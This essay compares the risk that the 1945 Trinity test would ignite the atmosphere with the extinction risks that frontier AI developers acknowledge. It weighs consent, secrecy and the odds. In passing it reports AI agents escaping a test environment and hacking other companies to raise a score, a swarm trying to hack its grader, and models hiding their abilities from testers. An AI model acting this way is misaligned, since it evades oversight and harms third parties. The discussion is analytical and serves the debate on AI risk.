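Conant's knowledge of the ignition question helps the defence a little. He belonged to the Top Policy Group, so someone with authority from the president had at least heard of the danger. The missing paperwork proves little either way. Smyth acknowledges in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's history of the project, that officials often left even the bomb out of their records for security. But if Conant saw no need to raise the matter because he trusted Bethe's answer, the defence depends on Bethe being right, and Roosevelt's approval adds very little.

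### The danger of refusing

In 1942, giving up the bomb did not look safe. The Allies feared a German weapon until 1944, when the ALSOS mission, an intelligence team sent to look for one, dispelled those fears, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). Ellsberg told The Real News Network that the fear rested on an assumption rather than intelligence, but he thought the assumption quite plausible, since German scientists had discovered fission and were somewhat ahead at the start. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, serious German efforts ended in 1942, largely for logistical reasons. The Americans did not know that, and their decision has to be judged by what they knew at the time.

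Ignition makes this defence stronger in one respect, since a German test would have carried the same danger. Let *p* be the chance that a nuclear explosion ignites the atmosphere, and *q* the chance that a rival sets one off if the Americans do not. An American test runs a risk of *p*. Holding back still leaves a risk of *p* × *q*, so the test adds only *p* × (1 − *q*). If a rival is certain to go ahead, *q* is 1 and American restraint saves nobody. If the rival has one chance in four, restraint removes three quarters of the danger. (AI companies now make a related argument about their competitors.)

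Even in 1942, the race with Germany was a better reason for building a bomb than for exploding one. Testing first would not have stopped Germany from testing. If the physicists had found that ignition was a real possibility, the obvious way to protect everyone would have been to warn other governments, perhaps even Germany's, since no government would want to destroy its own country. A warning would have revealed the American interest in a bomb, and the Germans might have taken it for a trick, but it would at least have addressed the danger.

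The German threat was gone by May 1945. The only serious rival left was the Soviet Union, which did not test a bomb until August 1949. A defender could have argued in July 1945 that someone would eventually explode one anyway. That is probably true, but the Soviet test was about four years away, which left ample time for outside checks. By Ellsberg's account, the Franck committee wanted no test at all unless the Soviet Union took part.

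There were other reasons for testing in July. On 23 April 1945, as Germany collapsed, Groves (1945) wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the bomb should help win the war more quickly and save American lives. That argument did not depend on Germany still being in the war. Carr points out that fighting was still going on in Burma, China, Borneo and the Philippines. In his introduction to Serber, Rhodes writes that Truman's advisers expected an invasion of Japan to kill tens of thousands of Americans and hundreds of thousands of Japanese. According to Hillaby's (1956) review of Compton's memoir, Compton thought that the emperor would have surrendered if he could, but that fanatics would have fought on. Teller wrote to Szilard that using the bomb in combat might convince people that the next war would be fatal.

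Carr also explains why the scientists wanted a test before using the bomb in combat. The plutonium bomb depended on explosives squeezing its core evenly from all sides, which nobody had done at full scale with a real core. If a bomb dropped on Japan had failed, the Americans would have lost the advantage of surprise and might have given Japan a large amount of plutonium.

The uranium bomb had a simpler design, and the Army dropped it on Hiroshima without testing it first. Cancelling Trinity would therefore only have delayed the first nuclear explosion, and any chance of ignition, by three weeks and moved it from New Mexico to Japan. Developing the bomb without testing it, as Ellsberg suggests, would have avoided the risk only if the government had also refrained from using it. The choice in July was about using the bomb as well as testing it, which puts more of the responsibility on Truman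 and Stimson, who controlled its use.

It also allows a rough comparison of the stakes. If the bomb saved half a million lives, which is a generous estimate, it saved about one in 4,600 of the people alive in 1945. Counting only lives, and leaving out everyone not yet born, the gamble was worth taking only if the chance of ignition was smaller than that. An earlier victory over Japan was a large good, but it could not have justified even a tenth of one per cent chance of ignition.

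Compton's own view was much stricter. He preferred Nazi slavery to any chance of ending mankind, and he made no exception for the possibility that Germany was ahead. If losing to Hitler was better than running the risk, then a longer war against Japan, which the Allies were already winning, was certainly better too. Compton therefore could not have defended the test by appealing to the war, but only by saying, as Bethe did, that the calculations had ruled out the chance of catastrophe.

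### Secrecy in wartime

Governments at war impose grave risks without asking the people who bear them. They conscript soldiers and send convoys through waters patrolled by enemy submarines, and nobody expects them to hold a vote on the date of an invasion. Discussing ignition in public would also have revealed the bomb project. Churchill described the general attitude in 1954, when he told the Commons that as few responsible people as possible talked about such things.

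Officials had reason to worry about leaks. The project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to Aftergood (2014), who drew on its official security history. Edmondson tells of Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, catching one of the few informed congressmen talking to a reporter who had apparently heard about the money. Rayburn told the reporter that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter didn't. A defender could say that the secret nearly got out and that each extra person told would have made a leak more likely.

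Atmospheric ignition, however, differed from ordinary wartime risks. A government that conscripts its citizens asks them to defend a country in which they have some share, and the danger can be terrible but has limits. Ignition would have killed neutrals, enemy children and everyone who had never heard of the war.

Being unable to ask for someone's consent excuses acting without it only in some circumstances. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious stranger to save the stranger's life, but may not remove the stranger's kidney for another patient, however urgently that patient needs it. Nobody asked the public about ignition because the project was secret, but secrecy does not make up for the lack of consent, because the test was not for the benefit of most of the people it might have killed.

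Roosevelt and Churchill considered telling other countries about the bomb, though not about ignition. The physicist Niels Bohr had pressed both of them to bring in the Soviet Union before an arms race began. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, a note of their conversation in September 1944, records that they rejected the idea of informing the world and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. They kept even this decision so secret that after Roosevelt died, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of it, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy, according to the State Department's edition of the note. Meanwhile Soviet spies were working inside Los Alamos, so the secrecy kept information from Congress more effectively than from Stalin.

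The scientists could have told a few officials and legislators about the ignition risk without telling the public. The Quebec Agreement had created a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans (Stimson, Bush and Conant), two Britons and a Canadian to keep "all sections of the project under constant review". The agreement entitled the committee and its technical advisers to a complete exchange of information. Conant could have put ignition on its agenda without telling anyone who did not already know about the bomb. The War Department also briefed legislators in private whenever it needed money, and Patterson proposed sending two senators and two congressmen "of outstanding discretion and reliability" to see the plants.

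The project could also handle secret disagreement among its scientists. The Franck committee and the panel that advised Stimson gave opposite advice about using the bomb on Japan, as the CERN Courier describes, and neither made the argument public. Officials could have arranged a similar dispute about ignition. The Swiss and the Brazilians would still have had no say, but the question would have gone to people with some claim to represent the public, rather than staying with the physicists.

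### Which defences depend on the odds

The appeals to lawful authority and to secrecy do not depend on how likely ignition was. If Roosevelt's approval entitled the project to risk everyone's life, it did so whether the chance was one in a billion or one in ten, and the need for secrecy was the same in either case. Hardly anyone would accept that a president may secretly approve a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody, which is a good reason to distrust both defences on their own.

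The argument about a rival also holds at any probability of ignition, but only if the rival is certain to go ahead and waiting would achieve nothing. Scientists could reasonably fear this in 1942, but it poorly described the situation in July 1945. The hope of ending the war with Japan sooner could justify only a very small chance of ignition, and by Compton's standard not even that.

Bethe's defence works only if the chance of ignition was zero, or so small that no sensible person would ask to be consulted. It is the most demanding of the four defences, but if he was right about the physics, it is also the only one that would satisfy someone in Brazil who owed Roosevelt no allegiance, had no part in the war and had never heard of the bomb.

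## The same charge against AI developers

Critics think Ellsberg's charge fits frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, better than it fitted the physicists. The heads of several of these companies have told the public that their own technology might kill everyone, so they cannot reply, as Bethe could, that there was no risk for the public to consent to.

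### Why AI might kill everyone

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, summarises the reasoning that worries many AI researchers. Human intelligence came from evolution and is probably nowhere near the highest level possible, and thinking does not seem to require a biological brain. So engineers could in principle build a machine far better than people at everything needed to gain power. They might do it soon, especially if AI systems start designing their own successors and each generation speeds up the next. Nobody yet knows how to solve alignment, the problem of giving such a machine goals that agree with human ones. Almost any goal would give a capable machine a reason to stop people switching it off and to gather resources, which could bring it into conflict with others who need them. It could act over the internet or persuade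 humans to act for it, so it would not need a robot body.

A small version of one of these steps has already happened at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies. They were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* that the agent had worked on its task for four and a half days and found that hacking its way out was the best way to do it. Taking over other companies' computers to raise a test score is the kind of behaviour the argument predicts, though the break-in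 did no enormous harm and is a long way from human extinction.

### What people in the industry have said about the odds

On 9 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could wipe out humanity, and gave odds of over ten per cent within a decade (post reproduced in TechSpot, 2026). He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He thought the risk from current models was low.

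Industry leaders had been making similar statements for years. Häggström cites two from 2023, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists several more. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports what two prominent researchers said in the same week as Hubinger.

| Speaker | Date | Figure or wording | Outcome | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
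| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | 2023 | No figure | "lights out for all of us", as a worst case | Häggström |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 2023 | 10 to 25 per cent | Existential risk, in Häggström's summary | Häggström |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25 per cent | Things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | No date given | As high as 20 per cent | AI catastrophe | Axios |
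| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | 9 September 2026 | ">10% within the next decade" | AI kills all humans | TechSpot |
| Paul Christiano, on joining OpenAI's foundation | September 2026 | "meaningful risk" | "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" | Semafor |
| Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 | September 2026 | 10 per cent is "a not unreasonable estimate" | Human extinction | Semafor |

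These estimates are all judgements, not calculations. Another physicist could have checked Bethe's working on nitrogen, but Hubinger's post contained no working, and there is no accepted theory from which anyone could derive his figure. Axios suggests that inside a laboratory, ten per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. The estimates also refer to different outcomes, so it would make no sense to average them. Hubinger means the death of everyone within ten years, while things could go "really, really badly" in ways that most people survive.

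These estimates are rough, but they matter a great deal to an ex ante judgment of the developers. An engineer who has a strong hunch that a bridge has a one in ten chance of collapsing should not open it to traffic on the grounds that it is only a hunch. The critics' charge requires that the developers sincerely believe their estimates.

Many readers doubted Hubinger's sincerity and took the post for an advertisement for the power of Anthropic's products, since the company was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation of perhaps two trillion dollars. This seems unlikely, because companies do not usually promote a share sale by announcing that they have no plan to stop their product from killing people. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that the post led David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science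 advisers, to call for a halt to the sale. Sincere people can still be mistaken, and Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously, said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills every human.

### Russian roulette and the rising bridge

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote a leading AI textbook, says AI developers are playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives without permission. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he criticized governments for allowing this. Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* quotes him calling the governments' conduct "a total dereliction of duty".

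Russell's complaint is that private companies are playing Russian roulette with the revolver held to everyone else's head, when a player normally holds it to his own. The odds in the metaphor are also fairly accurate. One bullet in six chambers gives about a 17 per cent chance of death, which is within the range Amodei gave in 2023.

Russell blames governments because he thinks the chief executives are trapped. He believes every one of them "wants to disarm" but cannot do it alone, because investors would replace them. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, adds that competitors would quickly take over their position. Russell said some of the executives had told him this in public and others in private. Nobody can check the private conversations, but Amodei and more than a thousand other employees of AI companies have since signed a public statement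 that competitive pressure stops any company from slowing down alone.

If that is right, only governments can stop every company at once, and they share the blame if they don't. But this does not excuse the executives. Rotblat could quit the Manhattan Project even though he could not stop it. Likewise, an executive whose investors would dismiss him for slowing down can slow down anyway and accept the dismissal.

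Häggström makes the charge through a story. He is in a taxi with two family members when a bridge ahead begins to rise. The driver asks whether they should try to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a one per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver with Altman, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release GPT-5.

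Häggström notes three differences between the driver and Altman. The driver knows the odds, but nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. Altman's decision could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it puts eight billion lives at risk instead of four. And the driver asks his passengers, while Altman has asked hardly anyone. Häggström thinks each difference gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

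The failure to ask the public is the clearest of these, although Häggström doubts that a doctor's standard of informed consent can work for the whole world and would accept a well-informed democratic decision instead. The unknown odds are less straightforward, because the true chance of catastrophe could be well below one per cent as well as above it. Häggström answers that developers must show the risk is small before they release a model. This seems fair, since a driver who had no idea whether the car would clear the gap would be no more reassuring than one who put the risk at one per cent.

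The analogy is weakest on the size of the benefit. Saving five minutes is so trivial that it is easy to refuse the risk, but a passenger who was bleeding to death on the way to hospital might well tell the driver to jump. Häggström grants that GPT-5 could do a great deal of good but says the possible loss is still many orders of magnitude greater. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases would be slower to accept that comparison.

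OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after Häggström dated his paper, and there was no catastrophe. This does not refute his argument, because a good outcome does not show that the risk was justified.

Häggström demands that a company show its next model is safe. Developers say they try to do this through safety frameworks, which are their own published rules on which model risks they will test for and what they will do about them. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, covered four abilities: hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and acting independently. Häggström thinks such tests fail for several reasons. Testers can't try every situation that will arise once millions of people use a model. A model clever enough to be dangerous may also be clever enough to hide its abilities from testers. Testers also have to run the model to test it, so any danger begins before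 they have a result.

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped during a test, which fits the last objection almost exactly. But Häggström goes too far when he calls the whole procedure, strictly speaking, useless. The same test showed OpenAI what its agents could do, so tests can reveal danger even if a model that passes them might still be dangerous.

### Insiders and their duty to warn

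Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on 9 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. His post, reproduced in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026), had 170 million views within a week. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself, "gambling with our lives". Hubinger gave his own estimate in reply to Coxon.

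Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic understood it well, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves despite the risk. He thought that preventing a catastrophe might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Ellsberg's evidence that the Manhattan Project scientists believed in the risk was disputed, but Coxon testified directly to what AI developers believe. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Hubinger agreed within hours, under his own name and while still working at Anthropic. Samuel Marks, another researcher there, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. Coxon also had little to gain. He told Axios that he had left two months before his shares in the company would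 have vested.

Michael Ellsberg, who helped edit his father Daniel's best-known books, argued in an interview with Shapira (*Facing AI Doom, Lessons from Daniel Ellsberg (Pentagon Papers)*) that people in AI companies have a duty to warn the public if they see internal estimates of the danger much higher than their leaders admit. He said the decision is not an internal corporate matter because it affects all of humanity.

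He based this on his father's experience. Michael says that in August 1964 everyone in the Pentagon knew within days that the public was hearing lies about the Gulf of Tonkin incident, the supposed attack on American ships that drew the United States further into Vietnam. Nobody said so, and Daniel Ellsberg waited until October 1969 to start copying the Pentagon Papers, for which he expected to go to prison for life. He later told potential whistleblowers that losing a job might be worth it if the danger to the public was great enough.

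This argument is about honesty more than consent, and it depends on a gap between what insiders believe and what their employers tell the public. That gap was enormous over Vietnam. Amodei is harder to accuse of hiding the danger, because he has told a news outlet that there is a 25 per cent chance of things going really badly. But Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press and express more fear in private. If he is right, Michael Ellsberg's rule applies to some extent, though neither Coxon nor Ellsberg cites a secret estimate that contradicts a public one.

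Michael Ellsberg also applied his father's work on nuclear command to AI. Daniel used to ask how many fingers were on the button, and Michael asks the same about plans to give everyone a superintelligent AI. He said that one or two per cent of people are sociopaths and that some would use it to do terrible harm. He puts the overall chance of doom at 99 per cent. He is a copywriter, and his estimate should carry much less weight than Hubinger's, but the duty he describes would apply even if the chance were far lower.

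There is no good evidence that Daniel Ellsberg ever compared atmospheric ignition with AI. He died in 2023, just as chatbots were becoming popular. His son Michael discussed AI with him that year and remembers him as "agnostic". Ellsberg didn't dismiss the danger, but he said AI wasn't his field and kept his focus on nuclear weapons. Michael believes he could have convinced his father with what is known now, but that is a guess. People who use *The Doomsday Machine* to criticize AI companies are applying Ellsberg's argument to a subject on which he took no position.

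### How critics use the ignition case

Häggström calls the Trinity test the "one striking predecessor" of the choice AI companies are making. He compares two cautious sentences. The report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller ends by calling further work on ignition "highly desirable". OpenAI's technical report on its 2023 model GPT-4 concluded that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that "further research is needed" on these risks. Häggström writes that the people in charge went ahead anyway in both cases.

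Häggström's comparison works for OpenAI but not for Los Alamos, because he has the order of events wrong. The physicists' report dates from August 1946, so nobody could have read its last sentence before the first bomb exploded in July 1945. He could fairly reply that if the physicists still wanted more work in 1946, the case against ignition can hardly have been complete a year earlier.

Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, used the episode as a warning about governments. In July 2026 he signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement on competitive pressure that Amodei also signed. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development. Many of them added personal comments, and a plain-text copy posted online preserves these in full (akrolsmir, 2026). Zhao wrote that the Manhattan Project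 "thought they might ignite all of the oxygen in the atmosphere" and ran the test anyway. He feared that an arms race with China would lead to similar recklessness with AI, which could result in "the general disempowerment of humanity".

Zhao gets the chemistry slightly wrong, since the physicists worried mainly about nitrogen. More importantly, the Trinity test is a poor example of an arms race leading to excessive risk, which is what he fears. If the scientists did take an excessive risk, they took it after Germany had dropped out of the race. This is a reason to doubt that AI companies will become more careful once one of them is safely ahead.

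Tegmark took a more practical lesson from 1942 and called on AI companies to calculate the probability that a powerful AI will escape human control. He named this probability the Compton constant. The idea comes from *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper he co-wrote on how well weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones. The name refers to a story, which the paper calls apocryphal, that Compton supported the Trinity test because he and his colleagues had estimated the chance of ignition at less than three in a hundred thousand.

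Pearl Buck's figure of three in a million is ten times smaller, and it was a limit on acceptable risk, not an estimate of the risk. Tegmark's constant is only an estimate, so somebody would still have to decide how high a figure was too high.

It is also doubtful that a company could calculate the constant today, because AI developers would have to predict the behaviour of systems that do not exist yet, whereas the physicists had a theory of how nuclei behave. Tegmark and his co-authors accept that their method needs testing in more realistic settings before it can estimate the real risk. Still, a company that published its working would give outsiders something to check, unlike the Manhattan Project or Hubinger with his estimate of ten per cent.

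### What makes the AI case worse

Critics give several reasons why AI developers have less excuse than the physicists had. The most obvious is that the developers admit to much higher odds. Hubinger's ten per cent is more than 30,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. Axios points out that almost nobody would accept such a risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. But the comparison with the physicists is a little unfair to any single company. The ignition risk came from one explosion, whereas Hubinger was estimating the risk from the whole world's AI development over ten years. Anthropic's own contribution must be smaller, though it is hard to say by how much.

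The developers are also private firms. Roosevelt's approval may not have covered ignition, but Oppenheimer could trace his orders back to an elected president. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* asks why "ruthless private companies" should have so much power over the human future. A government does not give a company a mandate by failing to stop it.

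AI developers also have a financial motive. Bove reports that analysts expected American spending on AI equipment and buildings to exceed $600 billion in 2026. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, commented on *Pacing the Frontier* that competition seemed to push all the companies to do as little as possible about catastrophic risks. Ord worried that physicists who wanted a bomb for their country would be too easily satisfied that it was safe, and people with fortunes at stake have at least as strong a motive to believe their work is safe. The Anthropic employees whom Coxon describes seem to be motivated more by fear than by money, like the physicists of 1942, who were afraid of what would happen if somebody worse built the bomb first.

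Those physicists could cite a war as a reason to take the risk, but the AI companies cannot. President Donald Trump cites rivalry with China instead, and said in July 2026 that "whoever wins with AI is going to win". Tegmark answered that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose, along with everyone else. He added that the Chinese government likes being in control and would never let a company create something that could overthrow it. Häggström notes that Western AI companies are largely responsible for the rivalry among themselves. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, which Google now owns, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each group started a company to build the technology more responsibly than the one it distrusted, and so added another competitor.

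Trinity was also a single test, while AI companies keep releasing new models. If every release has the same independent chance *p* of ending in catastrophe, the chance that at least one of *n* releases does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Häggström supposes a risk of two per cent per release, which some people might accept once. After 35 releases, the total risk passes fifty per cent.

This calculation assumes, probably wrongly, that the releases are independent. If alignment turns out to be easy, hundreds of models in a row could be safe. If it is hard, the outcome may depend on the first model powerful enough to take control, and the number of earlier releases would hardly matter. This offers little reassurance, because companies design each new model to be more capable than the last, and safe releases of weaker models are poor evidence that a stronger one will be safe.

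## How AI developers and their defenders answer

Most AI developers who respond accept that the danger is real. They argue that they reduce it by developing AI themselves, that waiting would also lead to deaths, or that they can correct their mistakes as they go. Some outsiders deny any serious risk of extinction. A few company heads have recently agreed with part of the critics' case and asked governments to take over some of the decisions.

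### A careful company among careless ones

Dario Amodei has argued that a careful developer should take part in building powerful AI. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) called its arrival a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". If it is inevitable, a company that stays out cannot prevent it and leaves the work to people who may take less care. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) added that holding back could place AI in the hands of authoritarian powers.

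Amodei (2026) gave the fullest version of the developers' answer on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the chance depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. On this view, a company that did these things well, and got others to copy it, could make the total risk lower than if the company did not exist.

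Amodei calls this the Race to the Top, and his best evidence for it comes from hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

This argument is easier to judge if we separate the risk a company adds from the risk that would exist without it. In an invented example, the other developers together run a 20 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, and a careful newcomer would add an independent risk of 2 per cent.

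| What happens | Risk from the others | Risk from the newcomer | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newcomer stays out | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| It joins, and the others copy its precautions | 15% | 2% | 16.7% |
| It joins, and the others hurry to keep up | 22% | 2% | 23.6% |

The newcomer does more good than harm only if it brings the others' risk below about 18.4 per cent. Amodei acknowledges that the net effect could be good or bad, because a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field.

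Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic's lead does more harm than Amodei acknowledges. He argues that by racing towards superintelligence, the company encourages others to do the same, and he considers the precautions they might copy from it "woefully inadequate". He also points out that Amodei admits a company can set an example from second place, so Anthropic's strategy does not require it to lead.

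Even good precautions could backfire. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, it is rational for developers who care only about themselves to take bigger risks than would be rational for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. If a technique cut the risk from 20 per cent to 10, a developer who would otherwise have waited might go ahead.

The hiring story is decent evidence that companies copy practices that attract recruits, but it is little help in judging the risk of extinction, since the practices they copy may be the ones that are easiest to adopt.

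Another problem is that every competitor can make the same argument. If five companies each consider the other four careless, all five have a reason to build, and each can believe it is reducing the risk. Several of today's companies started roughly this way. This objection is harder to apply to the argument about authoritarian powers, but Amodei himself has proposed an alternative to outrunning China. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him proposing export controls on chips, a block on Chinese access to remote data centres, and better protection for the secrets of American models. If those measures work, the race with China becomes a weaker excuse, as the race with Germany did after Germany surrendered.

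If Amodei is right that Anthropic lowers the total risk, the people exposed to its models would have a weaker complaint than Ellsberg made about Trinity, because the company would be removing more danger than it added. But they would have only the company's word for it. A farmer who starts a fire on his neighbours' land to stop a larger one may well save the village, but he should not have judged the risk alone if there was time to call them.

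### The cost of waiting

Amodei has personal reasons to want AI soon. He wrote in his September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by Sam Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman, mentions new treatments and better defences against cyberattack, and calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

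The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made many of the dangers famous, has turned this argument into a calculation. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects Russell's comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation might kill the patient, who will certainly die without treatment. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths.

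His simplest model rests on four assumptions:

- Only the interests of people alive today count, so the loss of all future generations does not enter the sum.
- Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left.
- If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent. That gives a life expectancy of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years.
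- If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately.

Let *x* be the chance that superintelligence goes badly. Launching it now, rather than never, raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

This figure is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year estimate. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same formula would give a limit of 33 per cent. Bostrom considers that estimate conservative, but it assumes that superintelligence, which does not yet exist, will almost eliminate ageing.

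Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at a risk of 96 per cent, because in practice developers can also wait. In a second model, safety research gradually lowers the risk while people go on dying of ordinary causes. The best policy is usually to launch at once if the initial risk is low, and to wait less than ten years if it is higher. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the risk soon becomes small, and very slow progress favours one because waiting achieves little. The best delay is longer if people care less about years in the distant future. For many of the model's settings, Bostrom would have developers move quickly until they have the capability, then pause briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

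At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or just under 0.8 per cent of the world's eight billion. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, delaying it by a year saves more of the people now alive if that cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. By this rough calculation, anyone who shares Evan Hubinger's estimate of ten per cent, and thinks another year of research could bring it down to nine, should prefer to wait. The benefits of AI are a strong argument against a permanent ban but a weak one against slowing down. Amodei also wants to slow down, and thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

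In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper and in one by Amodei "abhorrent". "Accelerationism" fits Bostrom's advice to hurry towards the capability better than it fits his advice to pause before using it.

Other critics object to what the calculation leaves out. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader said that ordinary people also want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. The reply was that this is true, and that caring about one's children favours waiting longer, though caring about one's parents favours the opposite. In another exchange, a critic said that society obviously should not base its decisions on the paper. The reply was that governments usually decide on an even narrower basis, since they give little weight to foreigners or to people who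 might live thousands of years from now. Governments do decide this way, but that does not justify it. When he introduced the online version, Bostrom emphasised that an overall judgement would have to include important factors he had not covered.

The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. Bostrom asks what would be good for people, which is a different question from who may choose it for them. His heart patient decides for himself whether to have the operation, and no surgeon may operate on a whole ward without asking just because the patients' average life expectancy would rise. The average also hides conflicts between people's interests. A woman of 85 with cancer might accept a very high risk for a chance of being cured, while a healthy man of 25 with small children might accept almost none, and nobody can launch superintelligence for only one of them.

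Defenders of AI developers can fairly respond that a woman with cancer could also complain if nobody asked her about delaying AI. Her complaint deserves an answer, but most people think it is worse to expose someone to a new danger than to be slow in rescuing them from one they already face.

### Correcting mistakes along the way

AI developers release one model after another and can study what goes wrong with each before they build the next. The Trinity scientists had no such opportunity, because the test could not ignite a small part of the atmosphere as a warning. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models a "gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and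 how it can go wrong.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on such limits, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

The best evidence that learning by steps can work is that a small accident helped change a powerful executive's mind. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out a break-in. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, but he names the incident as one of two things that convinced him that the whole industry must slow down.

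The other thing that convinced him, the speed of AI progress, counts against it. By his account, progress has become drastically faster since about the summer because AI now does so much of the work of building new AI. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That leaves very little time to act on a warning. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after his September essay. Companies can act faster than legislators, but any correction would then depend on them.

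Developers may also learn the wrong lessons from early accidents. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute who has also worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reed (2026) that he expects a crucial "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. He thinks the companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. If he is right about the shift, safe experience with weaker models would tell developers little about controlling smarter ones. This is only his expectation, and models may change gradually instead. But a developer who relies on correcting mistakes needs some reason to believe that people will survive the first serious one.

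In a commentary on OpenAI's statement, Downes (2026) called the company's evolving limits a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is a little harsh, since a company that had to demonstrate its safeguards might fail, but the proposal's value depends on who judges the demonstration.

Gradual release lets the public see what a technology does and object before the next version arrives, which nobody could do in July 1945. This only helps if someone who hears the objection can stop that version.

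### Denying that there is a serious risk

David Sacks, the president's adviser, thinks fears about AI are overblown and told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Some of the industry's fiercest critics also doubt that AI will kill everyone.

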